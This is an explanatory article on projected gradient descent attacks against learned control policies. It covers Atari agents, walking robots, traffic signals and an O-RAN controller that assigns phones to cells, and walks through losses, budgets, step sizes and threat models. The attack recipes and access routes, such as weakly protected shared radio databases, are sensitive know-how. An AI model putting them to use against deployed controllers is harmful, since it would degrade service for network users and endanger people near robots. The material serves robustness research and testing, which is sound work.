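# Projected gradient descent attacks on learned policies: perturbing input features and perturbing physical measurements

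## Learned policies, their observations and the places where noise can enter

A learned policy is a trained function that maps an observation to an action. Engineers train such policies to play video games, control robots and assign phones to the cells of a mobile network. A policy's only information about the world comes from its observations, so an attacker who can alter an observation can alter the action, and a small change can be enough if it is carefully computed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way to compute one. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step on the input in a direction that makes the policy's choice worse, and after each step brings the input back within a set of permitted changes. The damage depends on how large that set is, where the attacker can reach the data, and how much the attacker knows about the policy.

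### Policies, returns and action values

Policies of this kind usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. OpenAI's introduction to the subject, *Part 1*, defines the basic terms. The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. An *observation* is a description that may leave something out, such as a camera image or a list of signal strengths. At each step the policy turns an observation into an action, the world moves to a new state, and a number called the *reward* measures how good the result was. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, three successive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, called *weights*, to raise the expected return.

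OpenAI also warns that researchers often write the policy as a function of the state, $\pi(a \mid s)$, although in practice it depends on the observation. This usually does little harm, but in the study of attacks it obscures the most important distinction, because the attacker works by making the observation differ from the state.

Many policies choose through *action values*. The value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that approximates these values, and the policy built on it takes the action with the highest one:

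$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

The policy's choice depends only on how the network ranks the actions. Suppose the network gives one action a value of 5.1 and another 5.0. An attacker can reverse the decision by shifting the difference by slightly more than 0.1. If the original values were accurate, however, the two actions lead to nearly the same return, so the reversal does little harm.

The policy under attack is called the *victim*. Its weights are frozen after training, so the attacker changes only its inputs.

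### Evasion attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by stage. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for instance by inserting false examples into the training data. In an *evasion attack*, the adversary changes the outputs of a model already in use by modifying its inputs. PGD attacks on a frozen policy are evasion attacks. The taxonomy also sorts attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows it completely, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals, and gray-box attackers fall in between.

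Most early work on evasion attacks concerned image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) describe their study as the first of adversarial inputs against a reinforcement-learning policy at test time. They took fully trained policies for four Atari games and made limited changes to the screen images before they reached the network. In one example from Pong, the computed change amounts to a fake ball below the real one, and the policy misses the real ball and loses the point.

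Policies need a different measure of success from classifiers. A tester can count a classifier's errors because each image has a correct label. The actions a policy takes during a game have no such labels, and a poor action may have no effect or may lose the game. Huang and colleagues therefore measured the return, averaged over ten complete runs.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, extended it to cover a false observation. Their *state-adversarial Markov decision process* adds an adversary $\nu$, which replaces the true state $s$ with another state $\nu(s)$ before the policy acts, and a set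 $B(s)$ of the replacements allowed at $s$. One step then runs as follows:

$$\nu(s_t) \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The policy chooses its action from the false state, but the environment's transition rule $p$ determines the next state from the true one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are wrong, the car follows a route that would have been safe from the reported position but leads into a wall from the actual one.

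The expected return from a state, its *value*, shows exactly how far the adversary's reach extends. For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary,

$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\bigr],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The adversary $\nu$ appears once, inside the policy. Transitions and rewards keep the true $s$. Harm can still build up over a run, because each bad action takes the environment somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and the next action starts from there.

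Older models describe different problems. In a partially observed decision process, the observation is also imperfect, but it follows fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that these cannot represent an error someone has chosen for its effect. In a robust decision process, the policy receives the true state, but the transition rule is the worst one in a permitted set, which suits uncertainty about, say, the mass of a robot's arm. In a two-player game, the opponent acts directly on the world, and both players know the world's true state.

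The formal analysis assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state and follows the same rule at every step. When the weights are frozen, this assumption fits many published attacks. It also gives the attacker considerable knowledge, since $\nu$ takes the true state as its input. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this explicit. Its attacker observes the true state at every time step before choosing the false one, and has access to the victim's policy and defences.

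### Budgets and norms

Without a limit on the attacker the problem is trivial, because an attacker who can replace the whole observation can usually produce any action they want. The set $B(s)$ limits which observations the attacker can substitute. It generally contains every observation within a distance $\epsilon$ (epsilon) of the true one, where $\epsilon$ is called the *budget* and the rule for measuring distance is called a *norm*.

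If an attacker replaces the observation (0.50, 0.20) with (0.53, 0.16), the perturbation is (0.03, −0.04). Its *max norm* ($L_\infty$) is the largest change to any one coordinate, here 0.04. Its *L2 norm* is its straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$. The perturbation is therefore within a budget of 0.04 under the max norm but exceeds it under the L2 norm. For the same budget, the observations an attacker can reach form a square around the true point under the max norm and a circle inside that square under the L2 norm. The two shapes differ most at the square's corners, where both coordinates have changed by the full budget.

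A perturbation at a corner of the max-norm box changes each of $d$ coordinates by $\epsilon$ and has L2 length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the corners lie far from the original input when $d$ is large. The Atari policies of Huang and colleagues take four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 168. To compare the norms fairly, they limited the L2 attacker to perturbations of length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the max-norm attacker can change every pixel by 0.001, while the L2 attacker can change one pixel by 0.168 if it changes no others. They also tested the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which favours large changes to a few pixels.

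Most work on perturbed observations uses the max norm, which is easy to state and matches a sensor whose every reading has a bounded error. Max-norm budgets in different units can't be compared directly. For example, comparing an epsilon of 0.05 on features scaled from 0 to 1 with a limit of 9 decibels on a radio measurement requires calculating how changes in the measurement affect the features.

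### Features, measurements and the scene

A policy usually receives *features* that software has computed from sensor *measurements*, such as camera images, queue counts or received signal powers. An attacker can intervene at any stage of this process.

In a *digital attack*, the attacker changes the features inside the software by adding numbers directly to the policy's input. This requires access to the running program or its memory. The attacker can set each feature separately, and so can create combinations that no real measurement would produce.

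An attack on the measurement disturbs the sensor or its reading before the features are computed, and ordinary processing then carries the error into the features. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot policies that work from images and instructions, gives the example of aiming optical patterns at a camera, which corrupts the image before any digital processing begins but leaves the scene unchanged.

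An attack on the scene changes the true state of the world. The same survey describes attackers who displace objects around a robot, within the limits of what is physically feasible. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) studies a pure case, in which the attacker chooses the environment's starting condition to minimise the policy's expected reward. The observation may then be accurate, and a check on the sensors would find no fault. The state-adversarial process does not cover this case, because its attacker cannot change the state $s$ from which transitions start.

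Other recent work on robots makes similar distinctions. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security and privacy, separates altering real objects from injecting false stimuli into sensors. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) gives an ordered list of questions for classifying mixed attacks. Someone using the list checks whether the malicious content physically exists in the scene and the sensor reads it correctly before checking whether the adversary altered the raw signal. Some cases are still hard to classify. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to fool a classifier. The stickers are part of the true state, but they don't change the road, the traffic or the meaning of the sign, so the correct action stays the same, whereas moving a cup across a table changes the correct action.

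Attacks on the measurement and attacks on the scene are both called *physical attacks*. In both, the perturbation reaches the policy only through the normal processing, and in many studies researchers simulate the whole process. A perturbation is *realizable* if the attacker could produce it with the access they actually have. Vassilev and colleagues note that realizability is also a difficulty in cybersecurity, where a feature change that looks effective may not correspond to any working program or valid network traffic.

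### A controller that assigns phones to cells

Researchers have attacked one policy in a mobile network at both the features and the measurements. The Open Radio Access Network, or O-RAN, is an industry design that splits the radio side of a mobile network into components from different vendors. A central controller runs small applications called xApps that steer the network. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) puts their decision times between 10 milliseconds and a second, and describes deep reinforcement learning as the dominant way to build their policies.

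*Connection Management xAPP for O-RAN RIC* (Orhan, Swamy and colleagues, 2021) describes one such application, designed at Intel Labs to decide which cell should serve which phone. The traditional rule connects each phone to the cell it receives most strongly, regardless of the load on that cell. Suppose a phone could get 4 units of capacity from a strong cell shared with seven other phones, or 3 units from a weaker cell shared with one other. The traditional rule picks the strong cell, so the phone gets 4/8 = 0.5 units, although the weaker cell would have given it 3/2 = 1.5.

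The learned controller takes the load into account. Its processing chain has five steps:

1. Each phone measures the *reference signal received power*, or RSRP, of nearby cells and reports the readings to the network.
2. The controller converts each reading $P$ into an estimated link capacity, $c = \log_2(1 + P/N_0)$, where $N_0$ is the power of the receiver's noise. A signal 15 times as strong as the noise gives $\log_2 16 = 4$.
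3. It divides each capacity by the number of phones on that cell, which gives a data rate.
4. It sums capacities and rates over cells and phones. These sums are the features, four for each cell and two for each phone.
5. For every connection it could make next, it adds that connection to a graph of the network and computes a score for the result. The connection with the highest score wins, and the process repeats until every phone has a cell.

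The scoring function is a *graph neural network*, whose layers pass numbers along the graph's links so that each cell's numbers reflect its neighbourhood. The score is an action value, and training rewards connections that raise total throughput and the lowest rates at each cell. The controller leaves most phones where they are and reassigns only those near a cell's edge, for example where the two strongest RSRP readings are within 3 decibels of each other. The RSRP readings therefore determine both which phones the controller considers and what it decides for them.

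Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues, also largely from Intel, attacked this controller in *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024). Their simulated networks had six cells and 50 phones, which gives 300 possible links and, by the recipe above, 124 features for each candidate graph. Altering one RSRP reading changes at least two of those features together, the capacity totals of the cell and the phone, whereas an attacker inside the software can change either one alone.

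They judged performance by the *coverage rate*, the data rate at the 5th percentile of users. With no attack, the learned controller's coverage rate was 54% higher than that of the strongest-cell rule, which reached about 0.2 gigabits per second, so the controller reached about 0.31. The 54% is rough because the comparison used five simulated deployments, and with 50 phones the 5th percentile depends on the two or three worst-served users. Orhan and colleagues had reported coverage gains from 45% to 140%, depending on the network layout. The strongest-cell rule is also a floor for any attack test, because an operator whose learned controller falls below it would do better to switch the controller off.

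Balakrishnan and colleagues set out three threat models:

- **Compromised application.** The attacker controls the xApp and adds noise to the features.
- **Compromised telemetry.** The attacker sits on a link between the cells, the controller and its applications, and alters the RSRP reports in transit.
- **Compromised measurements.** The attacker disturbs the radio signal, so that the phones themselves report wrong values.

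Their experiments cover the application and the measurements. They did not test altered telemetry separately, though it enters the chain at the same place as a wrong measurement. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, still lists malicious xApps and false measurements that an attacker injects over the network's interfaces among the threats to O-RAN. Later researchers have also gone beyond simulation. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) reports over-the-air testbed results for a different application, which classifies interference.

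None of the three threat models changes the true state of the network. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the noise distorts the power readings but not the channels that carry users' data, so the phones, the cells and the real link capacities stay the same. The noise changes the assignment of phones to cells, and users' data rates then depend on the bad assignment and the true capacities, as in the state-adversarial process. This assumption is a modelling choice. If radio interference also degraded the data channels, it would alter the true state, and the model would leave out part of the harm.

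## How a PGD attack on a policy is built

At every time step, the attacker in the state-adversarial process looks for an observation within the budget that makes the frozen policy choose badly. The budget allows far too many observations to try one by one, so the attacker uses the network's gradient. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input features, rather than the weights as in training. This gradient shows how a small change in each feature would alter the output.

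### The algorithm

Let $x$ be the honest observation and $x^k$ the attacker's version of it after $k$ steps. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a *loss* $J$, a number that rises as the policy's choice gets worse.
2. Start from the honest observation, $x^0 = x$, or from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of $J$ at the current point. Move each coordinate by a fixed step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
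4. *Project* the result: if a coordinate now lies more than $\epsilon$ from its honest value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until $N$ steps are complete.
6. Pass $x^N$ to the victim, which acts on it. The environment moves to its next true state, and the attacker starts again from the next observation.

The gradient step and the projection together are

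$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\bigl(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^k))\bigr),$$

where $\Pi_{B(x)}$ is the projection onto the permitted set. The formula climbs the loss, despite the word "descent" in the method's name. Descending on $-J$ is the same thing.

Under a max-norm limit, the attacker needs only the sign of the gradient in each coordinate. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so to first order the best step moves every coordinate the full distance in its harmful direction, however little it contributes. An L2 norm limits the coordinates jointly, so the best step follows the gradient itself, which also reflects how much each feature matters.

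With a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the honest observation, the method reduces to the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x)).$$

Huang and colleagues used FGSM for their Atari attacks. FGSM uses the gradient at one point, so its perturbation can be weak when the gradient changes direction within the budget. PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step.

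The projection can also enforce limits other than size. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, let the attacker add imaginary vehicles to the queues on one road but not remove real ones. Their projection therefore sets negative changes to zero and leaves every other feature unchanged. The attacker must always measure the limit from the honest observation, because measuring it from the previous point at each step could let the total error grow without bound.

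### A flip worked by hand

Consider a policy with two features and two actions, whose action values are

$$Q_A = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad Q_B = 0.4\,x_1 + x_2.$$

At the observation (0.5, 0.4) these come to 0.7 and 0.6, so the policy takes A. Its margin over B is

$$Q_A - Q_B = 0.6\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 = 0.1.$$

The attacker shrinks the margin by lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$. Moving both by $\epsilon$ removes $0.6\epsilon + 0.5\epsilon = 1.1\epsilon$, so the action flips once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, call this distance the policy's *robust radius* at that observation, meaning the size of the largest max-norm box in which its decision stays the same. It is easy to calculate here because the action values are linear. For an ordinary deep network, the exact calculation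 takes a great deal of computation, and an attack that flips the action shows only that the radius is no larger than the perturbation it used.

At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attacker reports (0.4, 0.5). The action values become 0.65 and 0.66, and the policy takes B. FGSM reaches this point in one step. PGD reaches it in ten steps of 0.01, and the action flips only on the last step because the margin is still 0.001 after nine.

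Random noise with the same limit almost never flips the action. The false observations that flip it fill a triangle at one corner of the permitted square. Two of the triangle's sides are about 0.017 and 0.020 long, and the square's sides are 0.2, so the triangle covers about 0.4% of the square. About one uniform draw in 240 therefore flips the action, whereas the computed attack always does.

The gap grows with the number of features, because random changes mostly cancel and the attacker's changes add up. If the policy is linear and its $d$ features matter equally, the attack moves the margin by $\sqrt{3d}$ times the standard deviation of the change caused by uniform noise. That would be about 19 standard deviations for the 124 features in each of the mobile-network controller's candidate graphs. Real networks are not linear and their features do not matter equally, but the calculation shows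 why surviving random noise is weak evidence that a policy will survive an attack.

### Choosing a loss

A policy's actions have no correct labels, so the attacker has to decide what counts as a worse action. This decision can matter more than any other setting.

The simplest solution is to treat the action the policy would have taken, $a^*$, as the correct label. The loss is then the *cross-entropy* $J = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x')$, which rises as the policy's probability of repeating that action falls. If the network outputs action values, a *softmax* must first convert them to probabilities by exponentiating each value and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This loss can be computed from the policy alone, but it rises no matter which action replaces the original, even if the replacement is almost as good.

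In *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Wang (2022) starts instead from the expected action value under attack, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid x')\,Q(x,a)$, which an attacker would like to make as low as possible. The attacker may not have $Q$. But if the policy is optimal and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q/\mu}$ for some positive constant $\mu$, then $\log\pi$ ranks the actions just as $Q$ does, and the attacker can maximise

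$$J = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x')\,\log\pi(a \mid x).$$

This loss moves probability towards the actions that the policy is least likely to choose. It substitutes probability for value, which works only to the extent that less probable actions are also worse. A trained network might give two unlikely actions probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion for reasons unrelated to their value. In tests on three Atari games with seven PGD steps, Wang compared this loss with two simpler ones, which lower the probability of the best action or raise that of the worst. All three almost disabled undefended policies. They differed more clearly on policies trained to resist attacks, notably in Space Invaders, where Wang's loss did significantly more damage.

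#### Continuous actions

A robot's policy may output joint positions or torques instead of choosing from a list. Such a policy often gives a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the attacker can push the new distribution away from the old one. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When $\Sigma$ does not depend on the observation, it equals

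$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(\mu(x) - \mu(x')\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(x) - \mu(x')\bigr),$$

which is the squared change in the mean action, with more weight on directions in which the policy normally varies little. They call the result the *maximal action difference* attack, or MAD.

An attack using this loss fails if it starts from zero perturbation. At $x' = x$ the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Each step follows the sign of the gradient, which is zero too, so the attack never moves. A random start solves the problem, and so does adding noise to the gradient steps, as Zhang and colleagues do.

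They also prove that a policy's loss of value under the worst attack is at most a constant times the largest change in its action distribution. The change is measured by *total variation distance*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that do not overlap. The constant is

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, that comes to 19,802 times the largest reward. Two returns can never differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. Because it is an upper limit, a large change in action may still do very little harm.

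Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, address a different weakness. In the version of PGD they criticise, the attacker draws one random action from the policy and pushes away from it. The gradient then depends on the draw, and a policy with several good actions can switch to a neighbouring one. Their method, DAPGD, compares whole distributions through the *Bhattacharyya distance*, which grows as they overlap less:

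$$J = -\ln\int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid x')\,\pi(a \mid x)}\;da.$$

DAPGD was tested on three simulated driving tasks at $\epsilon = 0.1$. On the circle-following task, the average reward was 42.1 without an attack, 40.9 after 100 steps of PGD with sampled actions and 33.5 after 100 steps of DAPGD. An existing PGD variant that uses KL divergence, also a distribution-based loss, lowered it to 33.8, which is nearly all of DAPGD's improvement over PGD with sampled actions. The gap between the two was larger on the button-pressing task, where the reward was 9.1 without an attack, 7.0 under the KL variant and 5.4 under DAPGD.

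The Bhattacharyya distance itself may not explain that gap. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, it is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence. The gradients then have the same signs, so the attacks are identical if they start at the same point and use the same number and size of steps. The two losses can produce different attacks when the policy's covariance also changes with the observation. Otherwise, any difference in the results must come from chance or other implementation details.

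#### Action values from a critic

A loss based on how far an action has moved does not measure whether the new action is bad. Many training methods produce a *critic*, a second network that estimates action values, and an attacker who has one can choose $x'$ to minimise $Q(x, \pi(x'))$. The critic should receive the unperturbed observation $x$, because the action takes effect in the true state. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of this attack gave the critic the perturbed observation instead, and that correcting the error made the attack more successful.

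A critic can be inaccurate, and some training methods never produce one that scores actions. For these cases, Zhang and colleagues train a new critic by watching the frozen policy run, with a penalty that keeps its estimates from jumping when the action changes slightly. They call this the *Robust Sarsa* attack, after Sarsa, an older method for learning action values. They compared the attacks on simulated walking robots with no defence, and measured the average reward over 50 runs:

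| Robot and budget | No attack | Random noise | Existing critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, with the same policy and budget, MAD lowers the reward by 3% and Robust Sarsa lowers it by 80%. A tester who tried only MAD would have judged the policy safe. The existing critic is less useful for an attack because it estimates only the value of a state. An attacker using it has to search for a false observation with a low value, which may not cause the policy to take a bad action.

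#### A targeted loss for the mobile network

Sometimes the attacker knows in advance which action would be harmful and can aim for it directly. Saleh and colleagues' traffic attacker can raise the total probability of the signal phases that give the attacker's own road a green light. Balakrishnan and colleagues chose a targeted loss to attack the controller that assigns phones to cells, because merely disturbing its scores might move a phone to its second-best cell, which may still be a good outcome.

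The attacker instead tries to send every phone to the same large cell wherever possible. Crowding one cell lowers the data rate of everyone there and leaves other cells underused. The attacker only needs to know that this assignment is bad, not which assignment is best.

The controller's choice of the highest-scoring of its $K$ candidate graphs has no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the winner unchanged. In their own copy of the processing chain, the attackers therefore replace it with a softmax and maximise the log probability of a target connection $T$:

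$$J = \log\frac{e^{Q(G^{(T)})}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{Q(G^{(k)})}}.$$

Suppose three candidates score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and the last one leads to the target cell. Their softmax probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The loss rises at a rate of 0.81 per unit of the target's score and falls at rates of 0.51 and 0.31 per unit of the others. The gradient therefore pushes the target's score up and the other two down, with the stronger downward push on the highest score. The victim still picks the candidate with the highest score, so the attack succeeds at a given decision only if the target's score exceeds the other two.

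The same loss works whether the attacker changes features or RSRP readings. For an attack on the readings, the gradient passes back through the capacity formula and the sums as well as the network.

### Step size and total travel

Published attacks usually specify a number of steps $N$ and a step size $\alpha$. The *total travel*, $N\alpha/\epsilon$, helps compare attacks with different budgets $\epsilon$. It is the distance one coordinate would move if every step went in the same direction without projection, divided by the budget. At a total travel of 1.0, an attack that starts from the unperturbed observation can just reach the edge of the permitted box.

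*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing policies, uses a default travel of 1.0. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same default and describes it as typical. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.25 for its own attack and 5.0 for a reference attack that has access to the victim's gradients.

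| Attack | Steps | Step size | Total travel | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues, default | 10 | $\epsilon/10$ | 1.0 | Honest or random |
| Zhang, Duan and colleagues, PGD baseline | 10 or 20 | $\epsilon/N$ | 1.0 | Small random offset |
| Fan and colleagues, own attack | 25 | $0.05\epsilon$ | 1.25 | Honest |
| Saleh and colleagues | 10 | $0.15\epsilon$ | 1.5 | Honest |
| Duan and colleagues | 50 or 100 | 2/255, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 3.9 or 7.8 | Small random offset |
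| Fan and colleagues, reference attack | 100 | $0.05\epsilon$ | 5.0 | Not given |

Balakrishnan and colleagues used PGD on the mobile-network controller but did not report the number or size of the steps, so nobody can make this calculation for their results.

With a travel of 1.0, a feature reaches the edge of its budget only if every step goes in the right direction. If the gradient for one feature points the wrong way on the first of ten steps, that feature ends at 0.8 of its budget. With a travel of 1.5, the remaining nine steps would still take it to the edge.

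Combining a travel of 1.0 with a random start is riskier, because a random point may lie almost $2\epsilon$ from the corner the attacker needs. In the two-feature example at $\epsilon = 0.1$, an attack with a uniformly random start and a travel of 1.0 flips the action in only about 35% of attempts, although a successful perturbation always exists. A travel of 2.0 would reach the corner from every starting point. An attack on a real network may need more, because the network is not linear and the gradient can change direction along the way. A small random offset, such as the one Duan and colleagues use, avoids most of this problem and still gives a distribution-based loss a non-zero gradient.

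Short travel may help to explain an odd result in Mohan and colleagues' tests, where PGD did less damage than FGSM to a DQN policy. They trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft and plotted the return against budgets from 0 to 0.05. Their score is the area under that curve divided by the area with no attack, so a lower score means more damage. FGSM scored 0.793 and PGD 0.848. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step is already enough to cross a sensitive decision boundary, which explains why FGSM works but not why PGD does less damage. FGSM moves every feature with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its budget, while PGD with a travel of 1.0 does so only if no gradient changes sign. Travel may not be the whole cause, however, because a higher loss doesn't always mean a lower return.

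Against a policy with continuous actions, trained with soft actor-critic, the order was reversed, with FGSM scoring 0.967 and PGD 0.590. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed most of the damage. The library uses an L2 limit for continuous actions and a max norm for discrete ones, so these scores do not show which policy is more fragile.

One way to check the settings is to run the search for more steps and see whether the damage increases. Zhang and colleagues went from 10 steps to 50 against their most robust Atari policies, and the rewards did not fall any further. This rules out a search that was too short, but the check cannot detect misleading gradients, which can make PGD fail at any number of steps.

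### The worst attack over a whole episode

Even if PGD solved its problem perfectly at every time step, it might not produce the lowest possible return, because each search optimizes only the present decision. A good attacker might accept a harmless action now if it leads to a state where a later false observation does much more damage.

Suppose a robot walks beside a steep drop and can step left, stand still or step right. A step earns a reward of 1 and standing still earns nothing. After any of these actions, an undisturbed policy would earn another 10. With no discounting, the ordinary action values are 11, 10 and 11. An attacker who minimises these values makes the robot stand still. If the robot is then too far from the edge for later errors to matter, its return falls only to 10. An attacker who plans ahead makes the robot step right, because the next false observation can then make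 it walk over the edge. The robot loses the remaining 10 and ends with a return of 1. The ordinary action values don't include this loss because they are calculated as if nobody will interfere later.

Zhang and colleagues give an equation for the true worst case against a fixed policy:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\tilde V(s')\bigr].$$

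This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The attacker chooses the false state $\hat s$ that gives the lowest result. The term $\tilde V(s')$ on the right is the value of the next state if the optimal attack continues. A critic trained without attacks would instead give the next state's value under no attack. In the example, using $\tilde V(s')$ lowers the value of stepping right from 11 to 1.

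Zhang and colleagues prove that starting with a guess for $\tilde V$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the solution. This is practical for a small table of states, but with continuous features, each update would require a search over a neural network's inputs at every possible state. Nie and colleagues describe finding the optimal adversary as NP-hard, which means no known method solves all such problems efficiently.

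Some researchers train the attacker by reinforcement learning. The victim's weights are frozen, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker observes the true state, its action is a perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. It can learn from experience that a small error now leads to a fall later. ATLA, a method that Nie and colleagues describe, alternates between training such an attacker and training the policy. Training the attacker takes many runs of the environment, which Wang assumes an outside attacker cannot obtain. Someone testing their own policy usually has a simulator for these runs.

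Zhang, Duan and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called STAR. The sign of the gradient still sets the direction each feature moves. A second network, trained to lower the victim's long-run reward, assigns a larger share of the budget to the features it rates as most important in the current state. This adversary is less general than one that could choose any perturbation, but it has much less to learn.

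They tested STAR on two simulated four-legged robots, with 20 runs for each attack:

| Attack | Reward lost, Aliengo ($\epsilon = 0.025$) | Reward lost, ANYmal ($\epsilon = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| FGSM | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 22.0% | 35.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 25.5% | 35.8% |
| STAR | 33.9% | 45.4% |

STAR does the most damage even though its formula moves no feature by the full $\epsilon$. Under a linear approximation, moving every feature by the full $\epsilon$ raises the immediate loss the most, but this is evidently not the best way to lower the reward over a run. The size of STAR's advantage is less certain because the PGD attacks had a total travel of only 1.0. On Aliengo, doubling the number of steps without increasing the travel caused a further loss of 3.5 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. A PGD attack with longer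 travel, or with a critic's action values as its loss, might have come closer to STAR.

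## Attacking the policy's input features directly

Most of the experiments above use digital attacks. On a real system, the attacker would have to control the program that runs the policy or alter the data just before the program reads it.

### Access to the data

In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) attacked an xApp on a working radio testbed by altering its input data. The xApp is a program that detects interference, so it is a classifier, not a reinforcement-learning policy. A separate service turns radio samples into spectrograms, which are images of signal strength over time and frequency, and stores them in a database that all the xApps share. A malicious xApp with access to the classifier's weights perturbs the stored spectrogram before the classifier uses it. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, this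 cut the classifier's accuracy from 98% to 0%. For a second version that uses performance statistics instead of spectrograms, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 3.7%.

Such access is plausible. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) and *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) both cite a finding by the O-RAN Alliance's own security group that the databases lacked robust checks on who may read or change them.

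To mount a digital attack on the xApp that assigns phones to cells, the attacker has to control the xApp itself, as in the compromised-application threat model of Balakrishnan and colleagues. Access to the database would not be enough to set the features one by one, because the xApp computes them from the RSRP readings. A neighbouring application that rewrote the stored readings would be changing measurements.

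### A budget on scaled features

Balakrishnan and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and set a max-norm budget of $\epsilon$. In the original units, each feature can therefore change by up to $\epsilon$ times its range. Suppose the capacity totals of cells run from 0 to 200 and those of phones from 0 to 25. A budget of 0.064 then allows a change of 12.8 to a cell's total and 1.6 to a phone's. If a typical link has a capacity of 4, the attacker can add or remove the equivalent of three links at a cell but less than half a link at a phone.

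The same limit allows large relative changes to features with small values. If a phone's data rate is 5% of the maximum, its scaled value is 0.05, which the attacker could more than double. The attacker could also push it below zero unless the attack keeps features within their possible range. The change allowed in the original units also depends on the data used for scaling. If one unusual deployment doubles a feature's range, the same $\epsilon$ allows twice the change in those units.

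### Changing each candidate separately

Each time the controller assigns a phone, it scores $K$ candidate graphs, each with 124 features. The attacker can perturb every graph separately, so it has $124K$ values to choose. If ten phones are waiting and any of them could join any of the six cells, there are 60 candidates and 7,440 values. At most 300 RSRP readings underlie these values, however many candidates there are.

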